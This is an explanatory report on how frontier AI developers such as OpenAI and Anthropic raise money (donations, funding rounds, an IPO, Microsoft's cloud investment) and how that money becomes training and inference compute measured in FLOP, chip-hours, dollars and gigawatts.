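# How frontier AI developers are funded and how much computing their money buys

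## What a compute budget is and who pays for it

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that train the most capable AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes very large numbers of specialised chips. "Compute" is the calculating capacity these chips supply. A developer's compute budget is the amount of compute it can use over a period, usually a year, or the money it sets aside to pay for that compute.

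OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the money, chips and power behind AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on AI, puts recently announced data-center investments by AI and cloud companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers pay for much of this compute before the models it produces earn anything, so they need money from other sources.

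### What happens in a training run

A language model consists of billions of numbers, its parameters, which together turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run sets those numbers. Chips pass a batch of text through the model in small pieces called tokens (words or parts of words), compare the predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, moving to the next batch each time.

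The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a whole training run by Reflection AI, a US company that publishes its models for others to download. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. The company first tested each proposed change of design or data on a series of much smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It counted a change as a real gain only if it cut the computation needed to reach a given error by more than about 5%, since smaller differences could be noise. Pretraining, the long first stage of Beam's own training, then used 23.8 trillion tokens of text and code. A shorter stage taught the model to handle very long documents. Finally, in reinforcement learning, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as fixing software, and training strengthened the behavior that earned high scores.

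Pretraining used 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips for 21.9 days, and the main reinforcement learning campaign used about 10,500 for roughly four weeks. Chips built for AI calculation, such as the GB300, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, are called accelerators.

Developers need thousands of chips at once. Beam's pretraining took about 3.2 million chip-hours, or some 370 years on a single chip, and the model would not have fitted in one chip's memory. The chips therefore divide the text and the model among themselves and constantly exchange results to keep their copies of the parameters in step. This requires fast connections, so a developer needs one large block of well-connected chips for weeks, plus spares. Reflection gave the main job 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and kept the other eight for breakdowns and less urgent work.

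Beam's small trial models were experiments. The final training run produces the model a developer releases. R&D compute covers both, as well as generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Final runs accounted for less than half of R&D compute spending at all three companies that Denain and Wu (2026) could examine in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The cost of a final run is therefore much lower than the full cost of developing a model.

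Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. It uses the same kinds of chips as training, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about equally to R&D and to inference. Some training also involves the same kind of calculation as inference. During Beam's reinforcement learning, Reflection used between 3.9 and 5.4 chips to produce attempts at tasks for every chip that adjusted parameters. Roughly four fifths of the hardware was therefore doing inference-like work, but all of it counts as training because its purpose was to change the model.

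### Four units that do not convert into one another

Developers, investors and regulators measure compute in different ways, depending on what they need to know.

| Unit | What it measures | What a conversion into FLOP requires |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | The total arithmetic in a training run | Nothing |
| Chip-hours | Number of accelerators times hours of use | The chip's top speed and its utilisation |
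| Dollars | The cost of the compute | The price of a chip-hour, then the chip's top speed and utilisation |
| Gigawatts | The electric power of a data center | The type and number of chips, the hours they run, and their utilisation |

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical maximum speed that a training run achieves. It is often low because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

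The usual estimate of a training run's FLOP is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses this rule. For each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the chips work out the correction. This gives roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam's pretraining. The largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times as much, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Regulators like the unit because it does not depend on prices. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to models above 10^25 FLOP.

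A small Italian model shows how chip-hours can be converted into money and FLOP. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report in *EngGPT2* that they used about 250,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips. They estimated the cost at €500,000 by assuming a price of €2 an hour. To get FLOP, they multiplied the hours by the chip's top speed, 312 trillion operations a second, and by the utilisation they had observed, which was 21% in pretraining and 8% in a later stage. The result was 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The cost estimate depends on the assumed price, and the FLOP estimate on the utilisation.

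Chip-hours mean little unless the type of chip is known. Thomson, another model from 2026, took only 87,842 chip-hours, about a third of the Italian total, but on Nvidia's much newer B200. *Thomson* (2026) estimates the computation at 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the Italian figure. Each chip-hour therefore yielded about 23 times as much computation as one on the Italian chips. The totals alone don't show how much of that difference comes from faster hardware and how much from better utilisation.

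A compute figure also depends on which hours the developer counts. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours for an Indian-language model, explicitly excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches. The figure is fair for the released model but too low for estimating what the whole project cost.

Estimating a compute budget in dollars adds uncertainty about prices. To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The cost of the same run varies almost fivefold across these ranges.

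Capacity in gigawatts (billions of watts) describes the size of a data center, not the amount of work done there. AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and accelerators drew only about 40% of the power in them. Each generation of chips can also do more computing per gigawatt. OpenAI's capacity grew nine- or tenfold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold. AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which explains most of the difference over those two years.

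### Capital, commitments and spending

A company without large profits usually raises money through funding rounds, in which it sells new shares to a group of investors on agreed terms. The share price implies a value for the whole company, called the pre-money valuation before the new investment is added and the post-money valuation afterward. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). The post-money valuation was therefore $840 billion, and the new investors' share was about 13%, though OpenAI expected others to join the round later. The $840 billion figure applies the price of the new shares to every share in the company, and only the $110 billion was new money that OpenAI could spend on computing.

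Even the announced amount of a funding round is at first only a pledge. Investors may pay in instalments or attach conditions, and part of the money may go to someone other than the company. When Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company, before banks' fees, and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced. A further $26.0 billion came from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. These are strategic investors, which means they also sell to, buy from or compete with the company.

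A developer may also not yet have spent the money it has received. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before its listing. Its total spending was more than the $10 billion difference, because customers had been paying most of its bills. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $5.6 billion on compute and took in $11.6 billion of revenue (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

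A compute commitment is a contract to buy or lease a stated amount of computing over future years, and a developer can sign one before it has the money. Tully counts $630 billion of these contracts in Anthropic's prospectus. About 70% of that total is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes some $441 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, calculates $542 to $567 billion from the same document, and Mowshowitz calculates roughly $800 billion. A prospectus lists service agreements, equipment leases and options on later capacity separately, and the total depends on which of them the reader includes.

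Headlines often confuse multi-year commitments with yearly spending. Most of Forlini's $567 billion belongs to deals lasting between one and 20 years, so it is not comparable to OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 alone. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic would spend about $22 billion a year on compute and take roughly 28 years to spend Tully's $630 billion. The contracts are much shorter than that, so the company has in effect committed to increasing its yearly spending steeply. Its ability to do so depends on money it has not yet earned or raised.

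### Who pays

No parent company covers OpenAI's or Anthropic's costs, so their compute budgets depend on what investors will put in and what customers will pay. They own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI belong to larger companies that own many chips and can pay for compute with money from their other businesses. Their budgets are harder to see from outside. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power, and estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1.0 and 2.5 million at the end of 2025. The range is wide largely because Epoch does not know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other AI products. The middle estimates were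 about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, so having a rich parent company did not guarantee a developer more compute.

Smaller developers spend far less on compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported spending $141 million and $216 million respectively on R&D compute over their most recent twelve-month periods, according to Denain and Wu, compared with $5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. They too rely mainly on rented computing and outside investors. Reflection AI and Engineering Group, the Italian technology firm behind EngGPT2, are also smaller developers.

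All of these developers turn money into models in the same way. A developer's capital and revenue (or its parent's cash) determine which computing contracts it can sign and keep paying for. Those contracts, together with any chips it owns, determine how much compute it has in a given year. The developer divides that compute among inference for customers, research experiments and a final training run. How many FLOP the final run receives depends on its share of the compute, the chips used and their utilisation.

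## Equity funding from the first donations to the stock market

Equity funding is money that a company receives in exchange for a share of its ownership. Unlike a lender, a shareholder has no right to repayment and gains only if the company pays out profits or the shares rise in value. This suits developers that spend heavily for years before they earn much. OpenAI tried donations first, and its founders' emails, made public in a lawsuit, show in detail why it stopped relying on them.

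### DeepMind's backers and its sale to Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Its early backers included Peter Thiel's firm Founders Fund, the Hong Kong firm Horizons Ventures, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. Founders Fund and Horizons are venture capital firms, which buy shares in many young companies and expect a few large successes to make up for the failures. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports.

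The sale bought out the early investors and ended DeepMind's need for funding rounds. It also gave DeepMind better access to Google's computers. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, estimated in 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs, the accelerators then in use, from another Google laboratory to build AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of the board game Go. OpenAI had 600 GPUs in total at the time.

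### OpenAI's billion-dollar pledge

Sutskever, Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Musk later testified that they meant it as a counterpoint to DeepMind, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk argued for a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced that its donors had committed $1 billion.

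OpenAI's tax filings list about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, according to a court motion by OpenAI (2025). That is only 13% of the announced sum, and averages roughly $27 million a year. OpenAI says Musk gave less than $45 million and all other donors gave more than $90 million. Law360 reported that the figure for Musk at the trial was $38 million.

Brockman's notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk's complaint that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

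### The founders' estimate of future compute

OpenAI could manage on this money for its first year or so. In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that powerful ideas came from top people, and that large clusters of chips helped but mattered less. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that he had changed his mind by the summer of 2017.

Sutskever explained the change in an update to Musk on June 12, 2017. A laboratory can use compute to run many experiments at once or to run one big experiment quickly, and he thought that 95% of progress came from big, fast experiments. Until recently, nobody had known how to make hundreds of chips work on a single experiment. Universities could still compete with Google because its huge clusters let it run more experiments than they could, but not larger ones. New methods now allowed an experiment a hundred times larger than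 one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever concluded that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown 10- to 100-fold. This was already affecting OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores for a simplified one-against-one version, and the full game would need experiments at least ten times larger.

A month later he proposed a budget based on this argument. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of what they were doing if they must wait longer for a result. If the length of a run is more or less fixed, its size depends on the number and speed of the laboratory's chips. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory at the time, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000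 to 20,000. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at a cost of up to $12 million for hardware and $5 to $6 million for running it over the next year.

OpenAI could just about afford that step from donations, but not the ones after it. Sutskever expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year. Going from 600 to 5,000 GPUs is an eightfold increase, and two more like it, at the same prices, would have taken the yearly bill past $1 billion. Sutskever thought the total would stay manageable, and that less than $10 billion of hardware might be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities in most kinds of work.

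That estimate relied on a forecast that AI hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years. Individual chips improved far more slowly. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, had a top speed only about two and a half times that of the V100 from 2017. Developers who wanted much more compute had to spend more money to buy or rent many more chips, because engineering had not delivered the gains Sutskever expected. OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 alone is about five times his upper limit for the whole project.

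In his notes from November 2017, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018, and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster." The founders were worried about funding later years, for which they set a goal of $10 billion.

### Why donations could not pay for it

Musk thought the goal was hopeless for a charity. According to Brockman's notes, donors who saw a figure of $10 billion would "run to the hills." OpenAI, a research group of about a hundred people, expected to need billions of dollars every year. In *Fortune*, Vanian (2019) compared its needs with the $4.6 billion a year raised by United Way, which describes itself as the world's largest privately funded nonprofit.

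After talking to wealthy people about money, Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that there was an appetite for donations among them and a "very large appetite for investments from those people." The same people would put in far more if they could earn a profit. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and other later backers were also unwilling to give billions as gifts.

A nonprofit also paid more for the same computing. Fortune (2019) pointed out that many of OpenAI's rivals belonged to companies with large cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for server time. OpenAI had to pay those rates or find a cloud company willing to help. Sutskever still cited the cost of computing in 2023, in a talk published by STVP (2023), Stanford University's entrepreneurship program. He said he would have preferred, in a sense, for OpenAI to stay a nonprofit until it completed its mission, but data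 centers cost too much, and most of the money that AI start-ups raised went to cloud providers.

OpenAI's founders considered several ways to raise more money. In September 2017 they negotiated with Musk over a for-profit company, but the talks collapsed because he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, which would have immediately given OpenAI a budget of $1 billion, but the others refused. In January 2018 they considered raising $10 billion by selling a new digital currency, and dropped the idea within weeks. Musk left the board in February. In December 2018 he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

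OpenAI selected and published most of these documents while Musk was suing it, so they are one side's choice of evidence. The trial did not settle Musk's accusation that his co-founders had betrayed the nonprofit, because a jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Both sides agree, however, that by 2017 the founders were worried that AGI would require more money than a nonprofit could raise in donations. Musk accepts this in a court filing that OpenAI quotes.

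### A company with capped returns

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) said that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and that no existing legal form let it raise that much while protecting its mission.

OpenAI limited first-round investors to 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. The first investors included the venture firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn.

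Capping returns at 100 times the investment barely limits investors, since very few investments ever return that much. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and by 2021 Altman was describing it as "single digits", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

The new company soon allowed OpenAI to raise much more money. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, more than seven times the total donors gave between 2016 and 2020. Most of OpenAI's work moved into the company, and Fortune (2026) found in the nonprofit's tax filings that its yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019. In October 2019, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised."

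After raising larger rounds, OpenAI replaced the cap with ordinary shares in October 2025. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received a stake worth about $130 billion.

### Anthropic's first rounds and the billion-dollar seeds

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, was funded by investors rather than donors from the start. In May of that year it raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, the early DeepMind investor. The round brought in nearly as much as OpenAI's donors gave in five years.

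Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022, mostly from FTX and people around it. FTX went bankrupt that November. Anthropic kept the money, which it had already received, and the bankruptcy administrators later sold FTX's Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay FTX's customers. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had both long been interested in the risks of advanced AI, so Anthropic's early money came from a small circle that cared about its subject as well as its profits. The company turned to large financial institutions only later.

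By 2024, investors were putting similar or larger sums into companies that had only just started. A seed round, a company's first significant sale of shares, usually brings in a few million dollars. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion that September, when it had about ten employees and no product. Press reports put its valuation at $5 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in July 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led that round.

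The founders' reputations partly explain these prices, and the cost of compute explains why the companies needed so much money so early. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the range Denain and Wu assumed, $1 billion rents 10,000 accelerators for roughly four to eight years if none of it goes to staff. That is enough for serious research, but $1 billion covers only about a week of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026.

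### The rounds of 2024 to 2026

By then, the larger companies were raising sums that few investors could supply alone. The last column shows the share of the company that the new investors received, calculated as the sum raised divided by the post-money valuation.

| Date | Company | Sum | Post-money valuation | Lead investors | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital | 4% |
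| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank | 13% |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC, Coatue | 8% |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | SoftBank, Andreessen Horowitz and four others | 14% |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | 7% |

Rising valuations made these sums possible. OpenAI sold about 14% of the company for $122 billion. At its October 2024 valuation, raising the same amount would have meant selling about 45%, which its existing owners would probably not have accepted.

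The valuations rose because revenue did, and revenue rose faster. A common measure is run-rate revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's monthly revenue had reached $300 million in August 2024, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2024), so the October round valued the company at about 44 times its run-rate revenue. By March 2026 its revenue was $2 billion a month, and the multiple had fallen to about 36. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and more than $47 billion in May, according to the later announcement by Anthropic (2026). Its multiple fell from 27 to about 20 in a little over three months, even though its valuation more than doubled. These multiples are still very high by the standards of ordinary companies, and they make sense only if growth continues for years.

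The kind of investor changed as well. GIC, which led Anthropic's February round, manages money for the government of Singapore and had already put a significant sum into an earlier $13 billion Anthropic round (GIC, 2026). Pension managers, hedge funds and other sovereign funds joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's rounds. OpenAI also raised more than $3 billion for its March round from individuals through their banks (OpenAI, 2026).

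OpenAI raised $122 billion in the largest private funding round in history, and three companies supplied $110 billion of it. Amazon supplied $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank supplied $30 billion each. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to OpenAI, so about two thirds of the round came from the company's own suppliers.

### Conditions and instalments

All five rounds in the table include money that was conditional, due at a later date or part of an earlier announcement.

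Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could reportedly ask for all their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. The $40 billion round of March 2025 had a similar condition. It was to be paid in two stages, $10 billion soon after signing and $30 billion by the end of the year, but SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by then. OpenAI met both conditions when it completed its restructuring in October 2025. The conditions had given investors considerable influence over the end of the capped-profit scheme.

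Amazon accounts for $50 billion of the $122 billion in OpenAI's March 2026 round. Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That conditional money is 29% of the round, all of which OpenAI described as "committed capital".

Some of the money in Anthropic's funding rounds had been promised earlier. The $65 billion round of May 2026 includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so $50 billion was new. The $30 billion round of February includes part of an investment that Microsoft and Nvidia had announced the previous November. Anthropic did not say how large that part was, but the two companies had promised at most $15 billion in total, so at least half of the round was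 new.

Adding up announcements would therefore overstate what the developers received, because the same dollar can appear in two of them.

### How fast the largest round grew

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single round in October 2024 and $122 billion in another in March 2026, which works out at about sevenfold growth a year. That rate overstates the trend because it starts from a round smaller than the $10 billion that Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest in OpenAI in 2023.

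Comparing only record-setting rounds gives a lower growth rate. OpenAI's $40 billion round in March 2025 was the largest private round in history at the time, and it still ranked first when Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation*. OpenAI's $122 billion round closed exactly a year after its $40 billion round and was about three times as large. OpenAI's compute spending also roughly triples in 2026, so its fundraising kept pace with that spending for the year.

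Growth is slower over a longer period. The largest investment slightly more than doubled each year on average, from Microsoft's $1 billion in July 2019 to the $122 billion of March 2026. Leaving out Amazon's conditional $35 billion barely changes this rate, but it greatly changes any calculation over one year. Anthropic's rounds started smaller and grew faster, from $124 million to $65 billion in exactly five years, or about 3.5-fold a year.

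No company can keep tripling the size of its funding rounds for long by selling shares privately. Another tripling would have meant a round of more than $360 billion by March 2027. Primack (2026) argued in *Anthropic IPO leads AI's $235 billion dealmaking blitz* that AI companies now need more capital than any single part of the financial system can supply. OpenAI's record round had already taken months to close.

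### Anthropic's stock-market listing

An initial public offering (IPO) lets anyone with a brokerage account buy a company's shares. The company must first publish a prospectus with audited accounts and a list of the risks to investors. Banks then collect orders, set a price, and sell the new shares just before trading begins. The buyers pay within days and attach no conditions. A listed company can also sell more shares later without negotiating a new valuation, because the market sets one every day.

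Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, amid talk that it might raise $100 billion. It began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19 after selling $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised five months earlier by SpaceX, Musk's rocket and AI company. Anthropic's final total was the $93.5 billion given earlier. That is 15% more than the initial $81.3 billion, and banks usually have the right to sell up to 15% more shares than planned if demand is strong.

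Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for private individuals. That would have been as much as $16 billion of the first $81.3 billion, about five times what OpenAI raised from individuals in March.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, and briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. By mid-afternoon they had fallen to about $95. A first-day rise is good for the buyers, but it also means the company could have charged more. At $95 a share, the same offering would have raised about $12 billion more. Judging by these prices, Anthropic was worth at least $1.4 trillion at the offer price, about 50% more than in May.

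The listing was the largest share sale ever held. Together with the private sale to chip and cloud companies, it brought Anthropic about $118 billion before fees, close to OpenAI's $122 billion but without the large conditional part. Primack put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $750 billion, within the range of the earlier counts. On that figure, the $118 billion covers less than a sixth of the commitments.

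### OpenAI's next round

In May 2026 OpenAI also seemed to be heading for a stock market listing. By September Altman had said it would not list its shares that year, and the company was in early talks about another private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

The talks went less smoothly than earlier ones. OpenAI was seeking about $30 billion, first at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and by late October at $1.25 trillion, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at the lower valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). On December 2 the round was still open, with an extended deadline, a target of $20 billion and about $11 billion raised, according to Pritchard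 (2026) in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, which draws on the Financial Times.

These figures come from press reports that do not quite agree. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) relays a post, attributed to the broadcaster CNBC, that put the sum at $15 billion as early as November 12. By either account, OpenAI was looking for about a sixth of what it had raised in March and had not found all of it after several weeks.

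Pritchard links the delay to Anthropic's listing. Private investors used to have little to compare OpenAI's price with except its own previous rounds. Now they can check the accounts and daily share price of its closest competitor, and they can buy that competitor's shares instead and sell them at any time. The price may therefore be a bigger obstacle than any shortage of money, since investors had just paid $93.5 billion for Anthropic's shares. OpenAI's valuation was still almost 50% higher than in March.

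A listing would give OpenAI access to the same buyers and would also release Amazon's $35 billion. With no listing in 2026, OpenAI has to wait for that money unless it reaches the technological milestone first.

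## How Microsoft's investment in OpenAI paid for computing

In 2019 OpenAI needed more computing than its donors could pay for, and Microsoft wanted large customers for Azure, its cloud business. That July Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which gave OpenAI money for computing, and OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider. The companies have renegotiated the deal several times since, as OpenAI's demand outgrew what one supplier would provide.

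### From an investment to a training run

In this kind of arrangement, the cloud company promises the developer money in return for a stake. It buys the chips and builds or leases the data center, and it keeps both. The developer trains its models there and pays for the use out of the investment, so much of the money comes back to the cloud company as revenue. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the New York Times in 2019 that much of its $1 billion investment would ultimately return to Microsoft, according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, a news item from the time.

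OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider and that the two companies would develop new supercomputers together within Azure. Bass (2019) reported that OpenAI would use Azure to train and run its models. Microsoft would also be OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results.

In May 2020, Microsoft described the first of these supercomputers, which it had built for OpenAI alone. It had 10,000 GPUs and more than 285,000 processor cores. Three years earlier, OpenAI had owned 600 GPUs. At roughly $10,000 each, the supercomputer's GPUs alone would have cost about $100 million, three quarters of what donors gave OpenAI in five years.

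OpenAI trained GPT-3, the language model it published that same month, on part of a Microsoft cluster of V100 chips. The run took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. A V100 has a top speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and Google researchers later estimated that OpenAI achieved about 21% of that. At that rate, 10,000 V100s would perform 2.6 × 10^17 operations a second and finish the run in about two weeks, using 3.3 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, roughly the list price of a V100 at the time, the run would cost about $10 million, or 1% of Microsoft's investment, leaving the rest for experiments, failed attempts, later models and staff.

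OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 only in June 2020, so it had one of the world's largest supercomputers before it had significant revenue. It did not have to raise the money to buy the machine first.

### Cash and cloud credits

A cloud credit is a balance that a customer can spend only on the provider's own services. An investor that pays in credits supplies computing and keeps its cash. Credits also cost the investor less than their face value, because cloud prices include a profit. Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 66% in the year to June 2026, according to its annual report. At that margin, $1 billion of credits would cost Microsoft about $340 million to provide. The saving on AI computing is probably smaller, because the 66% figure also covers office software, and Microsoft says that its spending on AI infrastructure has lowered the margin.

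Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published how much of any of Microsoft's investments came as cash and how much as credits. The news site Semafor reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of that year's $10 billion, and that a significant part of it came as cloud computing rather than cash.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly $2 billion more in 2021, before the multi-year investment of 2023. It has promised a total of $13 billion and had supplied $11.7 billion of that by the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing. News reports often treat the whole sum as already invested. Ammon News, for example, put the investment at more than $13 billion.

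The split between cash and credits made little difference to OpenAI's purchases of computing. As long as OpenAI could use only Azure, any cash it spent on cloud computing went back to Microsoft, as credits did. OpenAI needed cash for everything Azure did not sell, especially salaries.

### What each side got from the terms

When Microsoft announced its 2023 investment in OpenAI, it said that its cloud, Azure, would run all of OpenAI's research and products, as well as its services for other developers. This exclusive arrangement gave Microsoft a customer whose demand was large and predictable enough to justify new data centers. But OpenAI could not move a training run to a cheaper cloud, and its plans depended on how fast Microsoft added capacity.

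The dedicated supercomputers partly made up for this, because an ordinary cloud customer in 2020 could not easily rent thousands of closely connected chips at once. In 2023, Microsoft promised to build more of them for OpenAI. Microsoft learned how to build and operate these systems, and could sell similar ones to other customers.

Microsoft's licence allowed it to put OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the Bing search engine, and to sell access to the models through Azure. Microsoft could therefore use leading models without training them itself. OpenAI reached Microsoft's business customers this way, but those customers could now buy OpenAI's technology from Microsoft instead of from OpenAI.

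OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which it owes even when it makes a loss. Press reports put the share at 20%, but neither company has confirmed this. Microsoft received $493.8 million in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025, according to leaked documents described in Storyboard18's *Leaked papers reveal scale of OpenAI’s payments to Microsoft* (2025).

These sums are less than 20% of OpenAI's revenue. For 2024, 20% of its $3.7 billion revenue would have been $740 million. According to The Decoder, the leaked figures are what remained after subtracting Microsoft's payments to OpenAI, which were about 20% of Microsoft's revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. This could account for the gap in 2024. It fits 2025 less well, because 20% of that year's $13.07 billion revenue is $2.6 billion, and other leaked documents show that Microsoft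 paid OpenAI only $303 million. Either the percentage does not apply to all of OpenAI's revenue, or the documents count different payments.

As a large shareholder, Microsoft had to include part of OpenAI's losses in its own results. Its investment in OpenAI reduced its pre-tax income by $1.5 billion in the year to June 2024 and by $4.8 billion the year after. Over the same period, OpenAI's cloud bills added to Azure's sales, which Microsoft reported in a different part of its accounts from the losses.

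### Why one supplier was no longer enough

Microsoft relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing in stages. In 2024 it agreed to let OpenAI use some capacity from Microsoft's competitor Oracle. In January 2025 it replaced exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI look for computing elsewhere as long as it gave Microsoft the chance to supply it first. Microsoft could then take the contracts it wanted without having to build everything OpenAI asked for.

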